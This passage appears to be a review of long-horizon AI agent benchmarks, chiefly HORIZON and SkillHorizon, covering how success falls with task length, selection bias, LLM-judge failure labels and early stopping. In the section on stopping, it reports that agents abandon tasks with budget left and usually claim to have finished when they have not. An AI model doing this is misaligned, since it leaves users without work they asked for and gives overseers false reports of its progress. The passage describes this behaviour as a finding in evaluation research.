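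Depth extension doesn't necessarily add sequential depth either. An agent asked to make a.log read-only, display its permissions and make it writable again can write all three commands on one line. Similarly, if the instruction states every filter that Wang and colleagues add to HORIZON's database tasks, an agent that knows the database's structure can put them all in one query. These additions may still make the task harder, but a falling success rate would then reflect the difficulty of planning and writing more operations correctly, not necessarily a need for more feedback.

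An inserted state adds sequential depth when it reveals something the agent needs for its next decision and could not have planned for. The expired access token in APIFlow-Bench does this to a limited extent. The agent has to make a request to learn where to get new tokens, but it may then be able to put the remaining requests in a single script. Designers who want agents to respond to feedback repeatedly have to give them something new to discover at each level, and can use turn caps to check whether they have succeeded.

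Zou and colleagues aim for such discoveries by making later work depend on earlier evidence and results. Their runs average 52.8 turns, and the longest chain of actions linked by terminal feedback has a median length of 25 turns. But both figures describe what agents did without a cap, and an agent may respond to feedback it doesn't need.

The audit included only command-line tasks, so its percentages don't apply to websites or robots. If a web agent can make only one click per turn, it needs at least as many turns as clicks, even if it could have predicted every page. HORIZON's robot agent writes its whole plan in one reply, so it can't respond to feedback, however many movements the task requires. An evaluator would learn little about either agent from a low cap unless the interface let the agent both combine actions and pause to observe the results.

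## How success fell in HORIZON and which failures were recorded

Wang, Bai and colleagues used HORIZON to test two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on stretched tasks in four domains. Success became rare at the higher extension levels in every domain. The fall is too large to be chance, but the way the team chose the tasks makes it hard to tell how much of the fall comes from length. The team also used a language model to sort the failed runs into seven categories, and some of their conclusions about why agents fail go well beyond what the counts support.

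### Four domains and two models

On the project site, Wang and colleagues list the method and the extension levels for each domain.

| Domain | Source of the base tasks | Method | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | WebArena, a set of simulated sites including shops, a forum and a map | Breadth | 1 to 4 |
| Operating systems | AgentBench, tasks at a command line | Depth | 1 to 8 |
| Databases | MAC-SQL, a system that turns questions into queries | Depth (breadth in one figure of the paper) | 1 to 8 |
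| Robots | A simulation of two robot arms, built for the study | Breadth | 1 to 5 |

MAC-SQL has three components. One selects the relevant tables, another breaks the question into parts and writes the queries, and the last runs the queries and repairs errors. The database results therefore come from a model inside a system designed to break up complicated questions. A simpler agent might do worse on the same tasks.

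In the robot simulation, each arm had a three-fingered gripper, and the scene contained a red, a blue and a green cube. The model received the cubes' positions before it wrote its plan, and a person judged whether the plan had worked. The longest robot tasks had four or five subtasks but only three cubes, so some subtasks had to share a cube and were probably not independent.

### What happened to the success rates

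Each model attempted each set of tasks three times. Wang, Bai and colleagues plot the averages for all four domains and also list the numbers for the robot. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.926 ± 0.064 | 0.407 ± 0.170 | 0.259 ± 0.231 | 0.074 ± 0.064 |
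| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.963 ± 0.064 | 0.259 ± 0.064 | 0.111 ± 0.111 | 0.037 ± 0.064 |

These figures fit nine tasks at each length, each attempted three times. GPT-5-mini's averages would then be 25, 11, 7 and 2 successes out of 27, and Claude's would be 26, 7, 3 and 1. The number nine is an inference, but the standard deviations fit it too. For example, GPT-5-mini's standard deviation of 0.231 at the third length would result from solving four tasks in one run, three in another and none in the other.

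With nine tasks, solving one more raises a run's success rate by 11 percentage points. Results vary between identical runs even on much larger tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 software tasks, and the same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A fall from 25 successes to 11 is still far too large to be luck, though luck could easily explain the difference between the two models at the second length, 11 successes against 7.

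In the robot domain, success drops most at the first increase in length, by 52 points for GPT-5-mini and 70 for Claude, and the later drops are smaller. This doesn't fit the pattern that Wang, Bai and colleagues describe in every domain, where success holds steady or declines gradually before dropping sharply. GPT-5-mini's success rate after the first increase, 0.407, is also far below the 0.86 that the independence prediction gives for two tasks at its starting rate.

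Among the other domains, success collapsed at very low extension levels on websites but stayed moderate until higher levels on operating systems and databases. An extension level adds a different number of required actions in each domain, so these results don't show that agents can handle longer tasks at a command line than on a website.

### The breaking region

The breaking region is the range of extension levels over which success falls from fairly reliable to rare. Wang, Bai and colleagues expect the type of failure to change there too, from local mistakes that an agent can recover from to mistakes that ruin the whole run.

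The HORIZON paper rejects the idea of a universal breaking point, a single task length at which agents stop working. Different agents fail at different lengths, and the same agent fails at different lengths in different domains, depending on how much it can observe, how the environment changes and what its actions do. This seems right, because a stable limit for one agent on one kind of task would give no reason to expect the same limit elsewhere.

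The region needs a clearer boundary. The site's leaderboard lists each model's "break level", the first level at which success drops sharply, but no rule defines how large a drop must be to count as sharp. If a model lost 15 points at every level, two readers could reasonably pick different break levels.

Defining the region as the levels over which success falls from above 80% to below 20% would solve this. By that rule, GPT-5-mini's region on the robot tasks runs from the shortest tasks to the longest, while Claude's ends at the third length. Both regions cover most of the tested range, which is another reason to doubt that the robot curves show a sudden break.

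### How the choice of tasks affects the curves

For websites and operating systems, Wang, Bai and colleagues started with tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a perfect score in a baseline run. This was reasonable because a task that an agent can't do at its original length can't show the effect of length. But an agent's results on the same task vary from run to run, so some of its successes in a single run are lucky.

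A small calculation shows how much this can matter. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini three times on WebArena's 812 tasks, and it solved 54.8% on average. If, out of every 100 such tasks, it always solved 40, solved another 30 half the time and never solved the other 30, its average would be 55%, close to the real figure.

An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that the agent solved in one run will have about 55: the 40 reliable tasks and 15 of the 30 uncertain ones. In a new run, the agent would solve the 40 again but only about half of the 15, so its success rate would fall from 100% to 86% (47.5 out of 55) even though the tasks are the same. If the evaluator then joined the selected tasks in pairs, the rate would be about 75%, even if joining them added no difficulty.

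HORIZON's web and operating-system curves may therefore start too high. If the first point on a curve came from the baseline run, it would be 100% by construction, and part of the next drop would come from tasks the agent had first passed by luck. If it came from new runs, the first point would be unbiased, but the agent would still be less reliable on these tasks than its perfect baseline suggests. The selection can't explain a fall to near zero, but it could easily explain a moderate drop at the start.

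Repeated runs of real agents show the same effect. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 63.5% of tasks in an average attempt but only 49.1% in all five attempts. If an evaluator chose tasks that this agent had solved in a single trial attempt, it would fail about 23% of them at least once in the next four attempts. A weaker agent solved 34.4% in an average attempt and 15.5% in all five, so the share would be about 55%.

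Selection also skews the comparison between models, because the team chose the tasks based on GPT-5-mini's successes and not Claude's. An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing tasks with one set of runs, measuring the starting rate with another, and requiring several successes before a task qualifies.

The paper is also unclear about which tasks each point on the curves includes. In one passage, Wang, Bai and colleagues describe nested sets, so level 2 would include the level-1 tasks. According to the caption of the main graph, however, the accuracy at each level covers tasks with the same s. If an agent solved 90% of the level-1 tasks and 40% of an equal number of new level-2 tasks, its accuracy at level 2 would be 65% with nested sets but 40% with level-2 tasks alone. The robot figures fit the caption better, because nested sets would grow with each level.

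The site's guidelines for new tasks create a different kind of selection, because Wang and colleagues ask for tasks that show "meaningful performance degradation across extension levels". A contributor who lengthened a task and found that agents still solved it would have reason not to submit it. A benchmark built this way would show success falling with length even if agents could still solve many lengthened tasks. It would be better to accept tasks based on how well they are constructed, before anyone knows how agents perform on them.

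### Seven categories of failure

Wang, Bai and colleagues drew up seven categories from a review of earlier studies to describe why runs failed. They borrowed the overall approach from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product or process can go wrong.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes, or the agent fails to notice a change | Another program renames folders while the agent is sorting files |
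| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent follows only part of it | The agent overlooks an exception in the request |
| Planning error | The agent omits a step, puts steps in the wrong order or chooses a wrong action | The agent has to display all customers but exports the list instead |
| History error accumulation | Later work builds on an early mistake | An early table lacks a filter, and every later query uses that table |
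| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying a rule that is still in its record | The agent filters for new products but later adds a renewed one to the cart |
| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs is no longer in the text it can read | The agent scrolls down a long list and loses the figures at the top |
| False assumption | The agent treats an unchecked belief as a fact | The agent reads "126 records found" as the total number of reviews |

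The first four categories are process-level risks, which arise while the agent works. The other three are design-level risks, which come from how the agent was built.

The categories overlap. Wang, Bai and colleagues' longer definition of catastrophic forgetting includes cases caused by a limited context window, which is also the main cause of memory limitation. They present the agent that kept returning to the video games section without reporting the cancelled order's total as a case of accumulated error, but they explain an almost identical example as a loss of working memory.

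These examples are better as illustrations than as evidence, and they can't be used to estimate how often each failure occurs. They appear as raw traces, but the team describes making the web examples by choosing failure patterns from public analyses and writing short scenarios around them.

Some failures may also come from flaws in the task. In one database task, the agent had to find the account numbers of female clients who "are oldest and have lowest average salary". The agent looked for the oldest women in the district with the lowest average salary. The reference query sorted all the women by age first and used salary only to break ties. Either reading is defensible, but the agent's answer counted as wrong. In a web task, the agent reported that an order was "already canceled" when the expected answer was the single word "Canceled". Such flaws matter more in a joined task because each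 added part may contain one.

### Using a model as the judge

A language model assigned the categories. For each failed run, it received the full record and the list of categories, and had to name the primary failure, the step where it first occurred and a reason. Wang and colleagues say on the site that one run can show several types of failure, but the prompt allows only one answer.

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs as a check on the categories. Their agreement was κ = 0.61. Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

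κ = (pₒ - pₑ) / (1 - pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the labels match, and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's agreement with human labels on 40 runs was higher than the agreement between the experts, at κ = 0.84. If pₑ is one third, these values correspond to about 30 matches out of 40 between the experts and 36 out of 40 between the judge and a human.

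This shows that the judge can reproduce a person's labels fairly well, but the labels may be wrong, since another expert would have chosen differently on about a quarter of the runs. Forty runs are also too few to test the judge on rare categories, because a category that accounts for 2% of failures would appear less than once on average.

A later study, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), gives more reason for caution. Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. Two models then classified the mistakes. The models agreed fairly well on ten broad families of failure (κ = 0.66) but poorly on the detailed categories within them (κ = 0.30), so Rahman and colleagues drew no conclusions from single detailed categories. HORIZON has an advantage here because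 its seven categories are about as broad as the families.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is much harder. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake, and the highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. HORIZON's judge also has to name a step, but its published validation covers only the failure category. About 43% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' study had no single turning point, and a judge that must name one primary failure will name one for those runs too.

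Models can even have trouble telling whether a long run succeeded. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of people using computers, some paired with an instruction for a slightly different task. In one, the person drew a pentagon where the instruction called for a triangle, then coloured and exported the design correctly. On a set of recordings that other models had found hard, the best judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 71.8% of the correct runs and rejected 90.0% of the flawed ones. HORIZON's success rates don't depend on such a judge, but a judge that misses an error can't explain the failure it caused.

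### Failures by domain and by model

The table gives the main categories in each domain and for each model.

| Group | Runs | Success rate | Main categories, as shares of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | Planning 74.9%, environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating systems | 2,146 | 40.3% | Planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
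| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | Planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |
| Robots | 135 | 42.2% | Planning 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,718 | 33.4% | Planning 64.9%, memory limitation 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,414 | 39.9% | Planning 46.5%, environment 32.5%, instruction 16.5%, memory limitation 2.2% |

Planning errors are the largest category everywhere, partly because the category covers everything from a bad overall strategy to a mistyped command. The robot's 94.9% share is especially unsurprising, because the agent contributed only the plan to each run.

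Operating-system tasks account for more than two-thirds of the runs, so they largely determine the overall totals. They also show the clearest difference between the models. GPT-5-mini's failures on these tasks were mostly planning errors (57.7%) and memory limitations (24.6%), while Claude's were mostly environment (44.3%) and instruction (23.4%) failures.

The published figures contain several inconsistencies:

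- The paper counts 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. The site gives a total of 3,357, and one caption refers to more than 3,100 failed runs.
- The caption to the comparison of models calls them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are older. The counts match those for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 exactly, so the names in the caption are probably a mistake.
- The failure data for databases and robots come only from GPT runs, although the paper reports robot success rates for both models.
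- One chart puts the three design-level categories at 27.5% of all failures. The breakdown by model gives 20.8% for GPT and 6.6% for Claude, and no average of those two can be 27.5%.
- Claude's three largest categories and its design-level share add up to 102%.

Planning errors were still the most common label, but differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little.

### Whether longer tasks fail differently

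Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that longer tasks make failure more common and also change the mix of failures. This would matter to developers who test only short tasks. If agents mostly failed short tasks by misreading instructions and long ones by forgetting, these developers would work on the wrong problem.

Testing this requires the share of failures in each category at each extension level. The published breakdowns are by domain, by model and by the two combined, and they pool all the levels. They show that the mix of failures differs between websites and the command line, but not whether it changes as tasks in either domain get longer.

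The conclusion also lists catastrophic forgetting as a dominant cause of failure, alongside planning errors, but the counts by model don't support this. The three design-level categories made up 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures. Memory limitations alone made up 18.3%, which leaves 2.5% for the other two categories, forgetting and false assumptions. For Claude, those two made up 4.4%. Forgetting can therefore account for at most about 66 of the 1,995 failures, or 3%. The judge found accumulated error only in operating-system tasks, in 0.1% of the failures, which is about one run.

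These small counts may understate how much forgetting and accumulated error matter, because the judge has to find the primary failure and the step where it first occurs. If an agent makes a bad plan at step 5 and spends the next 40 steps building on it, the natural label is "planning error", and the accumulation goes unrecorded.

Rahman and colleagues measured directly how mistakes accumulate by comparing each step with the one before. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Mistakes that were not consequences of earlier ones made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

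This is good evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, and it suggests that HORIZON's count of one is a product of the labelling. It doesn't show that the mix of failures changes with the length of the task. The last third of a run may contain many inherited mistakes because the agent went wrong early, and an early mistake can also make the run long even when the task is short.

### Whether better models would help

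Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. They recommend better methods for dividing a goal into subgoals, checking and repairing plans during a run, and reminding the agent of earlier constraints.

One of their reasons is that the two models' success rates converge in the breaking region on websites, operating systems and databases, but any two success rates must converge as both approach zero. For example, if one agent gets each step right 95% of the time and another 97.5%, and a single mistake ruins the task, they complete 60% and 78% of ten-step tasks, a gap of 18 points. On hundred-step tasks, they succeed 0.6% and 8% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 7 points. Yet the better agent is 13 times as likely to succeed at that length, and at any given success rate it can handle tasks about twice as long.

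The failure data also suggest that the choice of model matters. Memory limitations made up 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's. On websites alone, the shares were 10.6% and 2.0%. Switching models seems to have removed much of this problem without the better memory systems that Wang, Bai and colleagues argue for, though some of these runs may have failed for other reasons instead.

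More fundamentally, the study compares two models of the same generation, so it can't show how a better generation would perform. It also doesn't compare a small and a large version of one model. Later results suggest that newer models get further. GPT-5.5 succeeded on most of Wang and Li's robot tasks, and agents have completed some of APIFlow-Bench's chains of twenty subtasks. Those tests use different tasks and give agents more feedback than HORIZON's robot had, so they don't measure how far the breaking region has moved.

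Evidence from other studies is mixed. Luo and colleagues also concluded from their tests in artificial worlds that progress would take more than simple scaling. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that adding scaffolding did not consistently make agents more reliable. Kim and colleagues found that training on shorter tasks also helps with longer ones, which suggests that changes to the model itself can help it handle longer tasks.

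The recommendation to check an agent's work has better support. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose among several finished runs of the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. The method improves results without changing the agent's model, but it needs several complete attempts, whereas Wang, Bai and colleagues have in mind repairs made during a run.

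Better models and better methods may both help, and evaluators could use HORIZON to compare them. They would need to run several generations of one model family on the same stretched tasks, with and without added planning and memory, and see which change lets the agent succeed at higher extension levels.

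## Workflows in which work and dependencies grow together

HORIZON lengthens a task either by joining independent parts or by adding steps towards a single goal. Real projects often grow in both ways at once. A company that documents more of its software has more pages to write, and more of those pages rely on figures from other pages. In SkillHorizon, Liu and colleagues build tasks that grow in both ways in seven simulated business environments: finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing.

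### Building a workflow from modules

The unit of construction is a module, a piece of business work such as publishing one page. Liu and colleagues write it as

m = (I, O, g)

Here I is the inputs the module needs, O is what it has to produce or change, and g is the conditions it must meet to count as complete. A program generates modules by applying reusable written procedures, called skills, to particular objects. The agent can read the skills but has to plan the work itself.

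When one module needs another's output, the program links them. A link can also carry conditions, such as that the output is the current version. The links form a directed acyclic graph, so no module depends, directly or indirectly, on its own output.

The small workflow below is a made-up example based on the rules of the documentation environment. For each page, the agent calculates usage limits, submits the page for review, obtains an engineering signoff and a security signoff, publishes the page and updates a project tracker. This is six operations per page, not counting reading.

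| Change to the workflow | Total operations | Longest chain of page versions |
|---|---|---|
| Start with page 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Add page 2, which needs nothing from page 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Add page 3, which uses the limits on page 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Add page 4, which combines the limits on pages 2 and 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Make page 4 use the limits on page 1 as well | 24 | 3 |
| Amend page 1 after the agent has published all four pages | 42 | 6 |

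Adding page 2 is breadth extension, and adding page 3 is depth extension. Page 4 is a join, because the agent can't finish it until two other pages are ready. The extra link from page 1 to page 4 is an example of long-range reuse. It adds no operations, but the agent needs page 1's limits again after working on other pages.

The amendment adds 18 operations but no pages. It makes pages 1, 3 and 4 out of date, and the agent has to revise them in that order. Page 2 is still valid. In the real documentation tasks, each amendment affected 2 to 29 published pages and left 3 to 56 others valid.

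The environments mix breadth and depth in different proportions. Documentation tasks grow mainly deeper, from 6–10 pages on 2–4 levels to 52–105 pages on 18–35 levels, with about three pages per level throughout. Manufacturing tasks grow mainly wider, from 12–14 orders on 2 levels to 140–272 orders on 4 or 5 levels.

### Measuring length with a reference run

Liu and colleagues keep a task only if their rule-based reference program can meet every requirement with the same public tools that agents use. This proves that the task is feasible even with its shared resources and amendments. The same run gives the task's length:

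L_ref = the sum, over all tool calls in the run, of (tokens in the call + tokens in its result)

The token count leaves out the initial instructions and any reasoning. Each task falls into one of five bands based on this count, named after their upper limits, from 64K to 1M tokens. The 1M band therefore includes every task above 512K.

Tasks of the same length in tokens can require very different numbers of actions. In the 1M band, the reference program carried out 681 to 1,083 business operations on documentation tasks and 2,221 to 5,092 on finance tasks.

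Successful runs give a rough check on how close the reference run is to the shortest possible run. The median successful run used 1.08 to 1.12 times as many tool calls as the reference run, depending on the model. The typical successful agent therefore didn't find a large shortcut, though a better agent might.

### Results from 64K to 1M tokens

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,050 tasks, 210 in each band, for a total of 5,250 runs. They report two scores. Local-goal completion is the average share of a task's local goals, such as accepted pages, that the agent has met by the end. Task success is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement.

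| Score (%) | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 52.4 |
| Task success, Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 39.5 | 22.9 |
| Task success, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8 | 53.8 | 43.8 | 37.1 | 26.2 |
| Task success, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 25.2 | 8.1 |
| Task success, GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4 | 23.3 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
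| Local-goal completion, average of the five | 90.4 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 46.8 |

An agent can complete a smaller percentage of a longer task and still get more done. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84% of the pages in the shortest documentation tasks and 41% in the longest, but the longest tasks had about ten times as many pages. Averaged over the models, the number of completed goals rose from the shortest band to the longest in six of the seven environments and fell in research.

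Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Grok 4.6 solved every documentation task in every band, while no model solved a single research or manufacturing task in the 1M band. In a separate test of 500 finance tasks, all in the 128K band, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 162 of 166 tasks about maintaining a financial release but only one of 167 about matching payments to invoices. The two kinds of task had similar lengths in tokens, so length can't explain the difference.

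### Why whole tasks fail when most parts succeed

On finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's local-goal completion fell only from 93.7% in the shortest band to 85.8% in the longest, but its task success fell from 66.7% to zero. The main reason is that task success requires every local goal, not that the agent does the parts well and then fails to put them together. A finance task in the 1M band has between 480 and 1,152 local goals, so an agent that completes 85.8% of them leaves roughly 70 to 160 unfinished.

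Only 11 of the 5,250 runs met every local goal but still failed the task, so the additional requirements for the whole task caused very few failures by themselves.

Among runs that met at least 90% of their local goals, task success fell from 95.3% in the shortest band to 71.6% in the longest. Task size helps explain this drop, because an agent that meets 90% of its goals misses one in a ten-goal task and ten in a hundred-goal task.

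Dependencies still matter, because a local goal often requires valid inputs from earlier work. The clearest evidence comes from the social media tasks, where agents sometimes ran a supplied script successfully and passed its output on unchanged, but the next operation rejected it. The average rejection rate rose from 3.4% in the 64K band to 16.5% in the 1M band. Most rejections concerned the list of earlier posts or the current audience figures, so the agents had probably given the script the wrong inputs. This pattern was not general, since the manufacturing environment rejected only one of 1,495 comparable submissions. Wan and colleagues found that most failures in APIFlow-Bench came at final delivery, after otherwise correct work.

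### Stopping with most of the allowance left

Agents often abandoned long tasks when they could have continued. They were allowed as many tool calls as the reference run used, plus half the number of those calls that carried out business operations. Among failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer, Liu and colleagues counted those where it had met less than a quarter of its local goals and had more than half of its allowance left. These runs made up 2.4% of the measured failed answers in the 64K band and 54.0% in the 1M band. As a share of all runs, they rose from 0.5% to 36.3%.

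In one 1M documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 calls. When the harness prompted the model to confirm, it submitted its final answer again.

Part of the rise would occur even if agents didn't stop sooner on longer tasks. An agent that always stopped after 172 calls could probably finish some of the shortest documentation tasks, but on this one it would leave 90% of its allowance unused. Gemini 3.8 Flash does seem to have stopped sooner on longer tasks. In the 1M band, its median failed answer came after 3.9% of the allowance, which would be about 67 calls if the allowance were 1,715. The reference program needed more calls than that for every documentation task.

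The instructions may have contributed to the early stopping, because they told agents they could end a task "whether complete or incomplete". But agents stop early elsewhere too. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of runs the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32% of the budget, and it usually claimed to have finished. Similar runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, so the agents that stopped probably still had useful work to do.

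Some agents may stop because they don't know what remains to be done. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on simulated cases in which they had to help a patient get care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of the runs that did not reach every required outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished. When two models received a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. This explanation fits SkillHorizon's documentation tasks less well, because their instructions list every page.

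Early stopping is also less common when the limit is tight. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where agents had 90 minutes, Li and colleagues found that only 19% of unresolved runs ended because the agent stopped on its own. Most of the others ran out of time.

Giving up also seems to explain why SkillHorizon's agents repaired fewer mistakes on longer tasks. After a part of the work failed a check, agents got it to pass within seven more checks 87.9% of the time in the 64K band and 73.0% of the time in the 1M band. The drop was 8.4 percentage points for Grok 4.6 and 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 1M band, agents failed all seven additional checks on only 2.3% of these parts. On another 24.7%, they made fewer than seven more checks and never passed.

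### What else grew with the work

Tasks in the 1M band have more modules, more links between modules, a longer record and a larger tool allowance than tasks in the 64K band. Because all four grow together, the main results can't show how much each contributes to the fall in success.

The longer record also triggers compaction. When the model's input reached an estimated 200,000 tokens, the harness had the model summarize the older conversation and replaced it with the summary. An agent can usually finish a 64K task before this happens, but will need several summaries to complete a 1M task. The business records remain available through the tools, so the agent can look up anything the summary omits.

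Liu and colleagues compared operations whose required inputs were still in the record with operations whose inputs a summary had removed. The first attempt passed 84.5% of the time when the inputs were present and 77.2% when they were missing. After further attempts, the rates were 91.8% and 89.8%, but agents needed about twice as many extra checks when the inputs were missing. Losing the inputs therefore seems to add effort more than it reduces final success, though the two groups of operations may also have differed in difficulty.

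Agents completed 71.3% of local goals in runs with compaction and 37.0% in runs without it. This doesn't show that compaction helps, because an agent that gives up early never reaches the 200,000 tokens that trigger compaction.

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested the effect of a growing record more directly. When they kept the instructions the same and increased the data in the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%. Adding compaction at 128,000 tokens changed the success rate by less than three percentage points for each of the three models they tried it on. Letting the agent process data with scripts helped more, raising GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3%. Even this test doesn't isolate the record completely, because an agent that has to list every exam in a spreadsheet has more entries to make when there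 are more courses.

According to the appendices to SkillHorizon, half of the field maintenance tasks introduced disruptions partway through, such as changes in supplies. Average success across the five models was 56.8% on these tasks and 65.6% on the others. Disruptions seem to add some difficulty, though far less than the whole increase from 64K to 1M does. The two groups of tasks may also have differed in other ways.

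In the other comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18% of 50 finance tasks in the main harness and 84% of the same tasks in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Codex uses a different tool interface, provider connection and compaction method, so we can't tell which of these differences helped. But at least on finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's very low scores in the main results clearly don't reflect a fixed limit of the model.

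Evaluators could tell these causes apart with the same task generators, which have separate settings for scale, links, resources and updates. They could add links while keeping the number of operations fixed, as in the fifth row of the example workflow, and then add independent modules without adding links.

### Whether longer tasks separate models better

Longer tasks separated the five models better only up to a point. The gap in task success between the best and worst models was 39 percentage points in the 64K band, 64 in the 256K band and 51 in the 1M band. Small differences in reliability can add up over a longer task. On six-segment tasks, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%, but Sonnet passed all six in 47% of its runs and GLM in 16%. The gaps shrink again once most models' success rates are close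 to zero, as Wang and colleagues found in HORIZON.

Partial credit can still distinguish models at that stage. The gap in local-goal completion on SkillHorizon kept growing, from 15 points in the shortest band to 52 in the longest. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, but their average partial scores differed. However, partial credit can hide differences in how many tasks models finish. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 49.5% and 48.9% partial credit, but Claude Opus finished more tasks.

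The ranking of models can also change with length. Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in SkillHorizon's 64K band, but in the 1M band it solved 17 of the 210 tasks, while DeepSeek solved 55. Qwen3.8-Flash also fell behind DeepSeek, but by only seven tasks, which could easily be chance.

A wide gap between models on long tasks may not carry over to another benchmark. Across all bands of SkillHorizon, Grok 4.6 succeeded on 71.8% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 18.6%. On BABA-Bench, Vasudevan and colleagues measured 52.5% for Grok 4.6 and 49.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They used a different harness and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting, whereas Liu and colleagues ran it at medium on SkillHorizon.

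## Do long tasks fail as often as their parts predict?

An agent that gets each of 20 parts right 95% of the time will usually get at least one wrong, so success inevitably drops when evaluators stretch a task and require every part to be right. To find out whether length does further harm, they can compare the success rate on the whole task with the rate its parts predict. Researchers made this comparison in two experiments and found large gaps in opposite directions.

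### The independence prediction

Suppose a task has two parts, and an agent gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. If success on one part makes success on the other neither more nor less likely, the agent gets both right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs. For n parts with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the independence prediction:

P(all parts succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

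If a task has n parts and each has the same success rate p, the predicted success rate for the whole task is pⁿ. With 20 parts at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task an agent can handle at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success or better | Steps at 80% success or better |
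|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 4 |
| 99% | 68 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements in the success rate per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can manage. Raising that rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but makes the longest manageable task about ten times as long. The formula assumes that the success rate stays constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

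Wang, Wen and colleagues give a more general version that always holds. The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the agent's chances of completing each step, given that it has completed every earlier one. The independence prediction replaces each of these chances with the success rate on that step by itself. It goes wrong when the two differ, for example because the record has grown long or the agent has learned something useful on the way.

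Success can drop steeply on longer tasks simply because the chances of succeeding at each part multiply. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that failure compounds non-linearly with length, and that skill at the parts doesn't reliably produce success on the whole. Both would be true even if length did no extra harm. In one of their examples, GPT-4 produced an acceptable travel plan only 0.6% of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of satisfying each of 20 constraints, it would satisfy all of them in about 1% of its plans.

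### A half-life measured in human work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's tasks, whose length is the time a skilled person needs. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then falls with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

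Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

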